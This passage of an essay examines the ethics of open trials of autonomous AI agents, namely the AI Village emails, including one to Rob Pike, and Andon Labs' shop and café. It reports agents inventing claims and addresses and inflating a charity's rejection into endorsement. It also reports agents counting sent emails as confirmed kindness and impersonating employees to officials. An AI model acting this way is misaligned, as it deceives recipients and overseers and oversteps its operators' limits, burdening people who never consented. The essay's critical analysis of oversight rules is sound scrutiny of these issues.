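In the last two rows the trial always helps, because a probability cannot rise above 1. If deployment is already 97% likely, a trial can raise the probability by at most 0.03, which is too little to outweigh a 5% reduction in harm. The inevitability claim matters so much to the defence because, if p is close to 1, there is little need to ask whether trials normalize anything.

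Defenders think that p is high, that a gift shop adds almost nothing to it, and that early lessons are valuable. Critics think that law and public opinion can still change p, and that companies may ignore the lessons. Publicity has weak effects on opinion, which suggests that d is small for the shop and the café. Pion could have a larger effect because it gives people the means to run such a business as well as the idea. The value of r depends on what other companies do with the findings, and there are few recorded examples of a company changing a product because of a failure in an open trial.

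The calculation leaves out the possible benefits of AI businesses. Andon Labs believes that well-supervised ones could make goods and services cheaper, so H should be the harm that remains after subtracting such benefits. Critics would add the harm that the trial itself does to the people around it, which is also missing and belongs on the right side of the inequality.

An open trial also has to do better than the other options, not just no trial. Suppose a closed trial teaches slightly less than the open one, so that r = 4, but raises the probability of deployment by only 0.005. With the same p and H, its expected harm is 0.905 × 96 = 86.9, a little lower than the 87.4 for the open trial with d = 0.02. If the open trial's d were 0.01, the open trial would have the lower expected harm.

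Some of these quantities can be roughly measured. Andon Labs could ask everyone on Pion's waiting list whether they would have handed a business to an AI without Pion, and how they first got the idea. The developers whose models Andon Labs tests could state which of their changes came from failures in open trials and which from simulations.

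## People who never agreed to take part

Any harm a trial does to the people around it should be weighed too, and many of them never chose to take part. Critics have reason to care because an agent that contacts strangers without asking forces them to deal with autonomous AI, and so presents such AI as something people have to put up with. The problem is more awkward for defenders, because they say open trials are better than using AI on people who are not told. Someone who mistakes an agent's email for a person's has not been told, even if the operator publishes a blog post about it a month later.

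### What the AI Village sent out

The agents in Sage's AI Village wrote to few outsiders until the autumn of 2025, when Sage told them to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One of them built a web tool for checking which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude models promoted it to NGOs. For another goal, they made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 of these emails in two weeks, and that most contained errors or invented claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

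Heifer International, the one charity that answered, turned the tool down in two separate replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. The agents used Heifer's name to recommend the tool, although Heifer had only answered a stranger's email.

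For the week of Christmas, Sage asked ten agents to do random acts of kindness and told them an act would count only if they got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. The agents mostly checked that each message was in their Sent folder. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary on Sage's website, puts the count at 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one clearly positive response, from a Canadian chair-caning business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which may contain mistakes.

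On Christmas Day an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the most common way of encoding text on the internet. Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code, which shows the email address of whoever wrote the change. About six minutes later it sent him six paragraphs of thanks, then began looking for its next recipient. The email ended with a notice that it came from an AI system and that conversations with it are public by default.

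Pike responded with an obscene post on the social network Bluesky. He complained that people who were spending trillions on toxic equipment and "blowing up society" had their machines thank him for striving for simpler software. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. Two other programmers complained directly to the agents. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, wrote "Stop," and Dan Abramov told them that spamming people is not a kindness.

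Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) reports that in the 1980s Pike designed a program that posted machine-generated text to an online forum for single people, where many readers took it for a person. This makes him an imperfect spokesman for the complaint, but it doesn't excuse Sage, since those readers hadn't agreed to an experiment either.

### Who should decide to write to a stranger

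Willison argued that Sage had misunderstood its own problem. Tekofsky's post, published a month before Christmas, was mainly about whether the agents lied. Willison expected agents to make mistakes and thought the fault lay in letting them send unsolicited email without human review. He said that contacting a stranger and taking up their time should remain a "uniquely human decision".

He based this partly on the contestable claim that AI agents can never have true agency, but his conclusion can stand without it. Writing to someone used to take the sender some effort, which limited how many people anyone could bother. An agent's operator spends very little effort per message, but each message still takes the reader just as long to deal with. Sage's emails took up little of people's time. If 300 people had each spent a minute on one, they would have lost five hours in total. But if each of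 Muse's 10 million accounts sent one such message a week, readers would lose more than 160,000 hours a week.

Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, conceded part of the argument. He said the agents had rarely emailed people until recently, so Sage had not worked out what to do about it. Sage had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and he said it should have done so during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little time but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, mocks the reply as breezy and quotes Binksmith's defence that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

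Watching the agents be kind is probably valuable, but Sage could have done it with people who had signed up. After the ban, the agents built a prototype web form for people to request help. The timing is also hard to defend. Sage had publicly described the false emails in November, but it had not fixed their cause when it set a goal in December that sent the same agents looking for strangers to thank.

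### Sage's rule today

Sage has since adopted something close to what Willison wanted. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that agents must ask for approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans. They submit the text and the recipient, and staff approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the person receiving them. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first or to contact other AI systems. A later version of the explanation, in AI Village's newsletter, keeps the rule, although the agents now run for eight hours a day instead of four.

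Sage's test improves on Willison's principle in one respect, because it requires considering the reader's interests. People decide to send spam every day, so a human decision protects nobody unless the human considers those interests. The recipient still has no say, however, and the rule works only if the agents follow it. Willison at first thought Sage should cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a whole computer could open a free account elsewhere, so some of the protection has to come from instructions.

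Other operators have no such rule. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to forge documents or use the operator's identity, but evidently not to write to strangers. Schneier was amused and remarked that many humans write to him in the same way. Operators have good reason to ask first, because they cannot tell beforehand which recipients will be amused and which will react like Pike.

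### A painter, the police and the suppliers

Andon Labs' agents caused fewer complaints but demanded more of people. A painter who worked on the San Francisco shop did not know that the client was an AI and did not want to do publicity for the lab. The OECD's incident entry on the shop, which draws on an NBC News report, mentions the painter's reaction alongside its concerns about hiring and surveillance. Agreeing to paint a shop for money is different from agreeing to take part in a demonstration of AI management, because the work then helps to promote a company the painter may not wish to promote. One sentence in Luna's first message would have let the painter choose whether to take part. Luna did not tell its job applicants either, so they lost the same choice.

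Mona's invented street sketch probably took up a few minutes of a Stockholm police officer's time. People submit bad sketches too, but the police have to deal with every application they receive, at public expense, and someone from the café could have gone outside and measured the street.

The suppliers had the most to put up with. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. PYMNTS reports that Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and bought replacements through a grocery delivery service. One of those deliveries came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off.

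Willison considered all this worse than the email to Pike, which Pike could at least have deleted. That judgment is fair in the case of the police, but less so for the suppliers, who earn money from the café and can charge for changes or drop a bad customer. Some evidently do drop such customers, since a post by Andon Market's agent mentions vendors who "ghost" it. The subject line does subtler harm, because a wholesaler who receives an "EMERGENCY" email about napkins every few days will be slower to open the next one, which may come from a restaurant whose freezer has failed.

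### Whether human review would spoil the experiment

Willison proposes that operators keep a person in the loop for "outbound actions that affect other people". But if staff approve every email, a good result may be due to the staff, and nobody learns what the agent would have done alone. To limit this problem, Sage otherwise sends its agents only one to four steering messages in a typical week.

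The 2026 fundraiser gives the objection some support. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), a post by the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes several outreach requests that were still unanswered during the campaign. Meanwhile, the agents promoted it on sites for AI agents, where they needed no permission. Tekofsky instead attributes this to a habit left over from a week of talking to outside agents, and calls the campaign fully autonomous. But if agents may approach other AIs freely and must wait for permission to approach humans, that rule partly explains the low total.

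Review need not cover everything, which weakens the objection. An agent can set prices, choose stock and plan shifts on its own while a person reads only what goes to outsiders. If staff log each blocked message and their reason for blocking it, they still learn what the agent would have sent, and lose only the stranger's response. The 300 emails of 2025 come to about 30 per working day, which a reviewer could read in half an hour. Review would be harder for a company with thousands of agents.

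Deciding which messages to review is harder. Sage's rule covers the first contact, so it would have caught the email to Pike but not most of the "EMERGENCY" emails, which went to suppliers Mona had already dealt with. A simple software limit would suit that problem better, such as one order per supplier per day unless a person lifts it.

Operators could also pay for the time they take from other people. Suppose a supplier's clerk, whose time costs $40 an hour, needs 15 minutes to undo a mistaken order. Ten corrections would cost the operator $100, slightly less than Mona wasted on delivery fees in two days. Payment makes sense for suppliers, who already put a price on their time, but it would not have satisfied Pike.

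The simplest remedy for the café would have been an agreement with its wholesalers before it opened. Andon Labs could have told them that an AI would be ordering, given them a human to call, and settled the charge for a cancelled order. Wholesalers who know they are dealing with an AI may behave differently, perhaps by checking odd orders more carefully or taking advantage of the agent. That would make the trial a little less realistic, but a commercial operator would probably have to make such agreements anyway. Officials cannot negotiate terms with an applicant, so a person should check the papers before they go to the police or the licensing office.

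### What research ethics would require

Rules for research on people start from individual consent. In the United States, the federal Common Rule requires researchers to explain a study and get participants' agreement beforehand. An ethics board can waive this if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) sets out similar steps for social research, much of it online. Researchers first ask whether individual consent is possible. If it isn't, they can seek the consent of a group or community, give public notice, or ask an independent board for a waiver.

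These rules fit the agent trials badly. The Common Rule mainly covers research with federal funding, so a startup or charity spending its own money usually isn't covered. It also defines a human subject as someone the researcher obtains information about, and Sage was studying its agents, not Pike. The people whose time a trial takes up may therefore not count as its subjects. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was easier to judge by such standards because the researchers set out to measure its effect on readers.

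In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology into society is itself an experiment, because some of its effects become known only in use. He groups 16 conditions for doing it responsibly under the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. Some concern caution, such as containing the risks, scaling up gradually, and being able and willing to stop. Others require the experimenters to compensate for harm they cannot reverse and to protect vulnerable people.

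Van de Poel differs from medical research mainly in how he treats consent. A new technology can affect thousands of people at once, and if each had to agree, any one of them could veto it. He therefore replaces individual consent with several conditions. People should be informed, be able to influence the experiment and be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. These conditions suit a café that deals with a whole street better than a signed form would. They are also stricter in one way, because they require public approval, and none of the operators asked a public body to approve its trial as an experiment.

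He also requires that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The Christmas emails fail this condition because volunteers who had agreed to receive surprise messages from AI agents could have shown Sage that the agents counted emails sent instead of kindnesses received. The café's supplier problems are harder to judge, since they arose from real deadlines and deliveries that a simulation might have left out.

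### Three trials scored

Six conditions drawn from these two traditions are enough to compare the trials that involved the most outsiders. The scores below cover only bystanders, because staff have contracts and guaranteed pay. A trial gets 2 points for each condition it meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. The AI Village's scores are based on its current rules.

| Condition | AI Village | Andon Market | Andon Café |
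|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2: the email to Pike had a clear AI notice | 1: customers know, but the painter did not | 0: Mona wrote to licensing officials under employees' names |
| Consent | 1: staff judge first contacts on the recipient's behalf | 0: nobody asked the painter | 0: nobody asked suppliers or officials |
| Ability to withdraw | 1: people can object, but only after a message arrives | 1: vendors can stop replying | 1: suppliers can leave, but officials cannot |
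| Compensation | 0: Sage's policy offers none | 1: pays for goods and work, but not for wasted time | 1: pays for goods, but not for wasted time |
| Stopping rule | 0: Sage plans longer hours and names no end | 0: a three-year lease and no published limit | 0: no published limit |
| Publication of failures | 2: researchers can get the full transcripts | 1: selected incidents, no full log | 1: selected incidents, no full log |
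| Total out of 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The café could score higher for publicity, since Andon Labs itself revealed most of Mona's mistakes, and the Village could score nothing for consent, since its recipients still don't give any. The totals also treat the conditions as interchangeable, which they are not, because publishing the transcripts tells researchers what happened to Pike without giving him a choice about it.

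Project Deal would score much higher, but only because it kept strangers out, so it could not show how agents treat them.

None of the three trials in the table has a published stopping rule, although this is the easiest condition to meet. Daily Sabah reported that it was unclear how long the café experiment would last. A rule could set a trigger instead of a closing date. For example, an agent that poses as a member of staff could lose its email account until someone finds out why it did so. Such a rule could have kept Mona from writing to the licensing office under a second employee's name.
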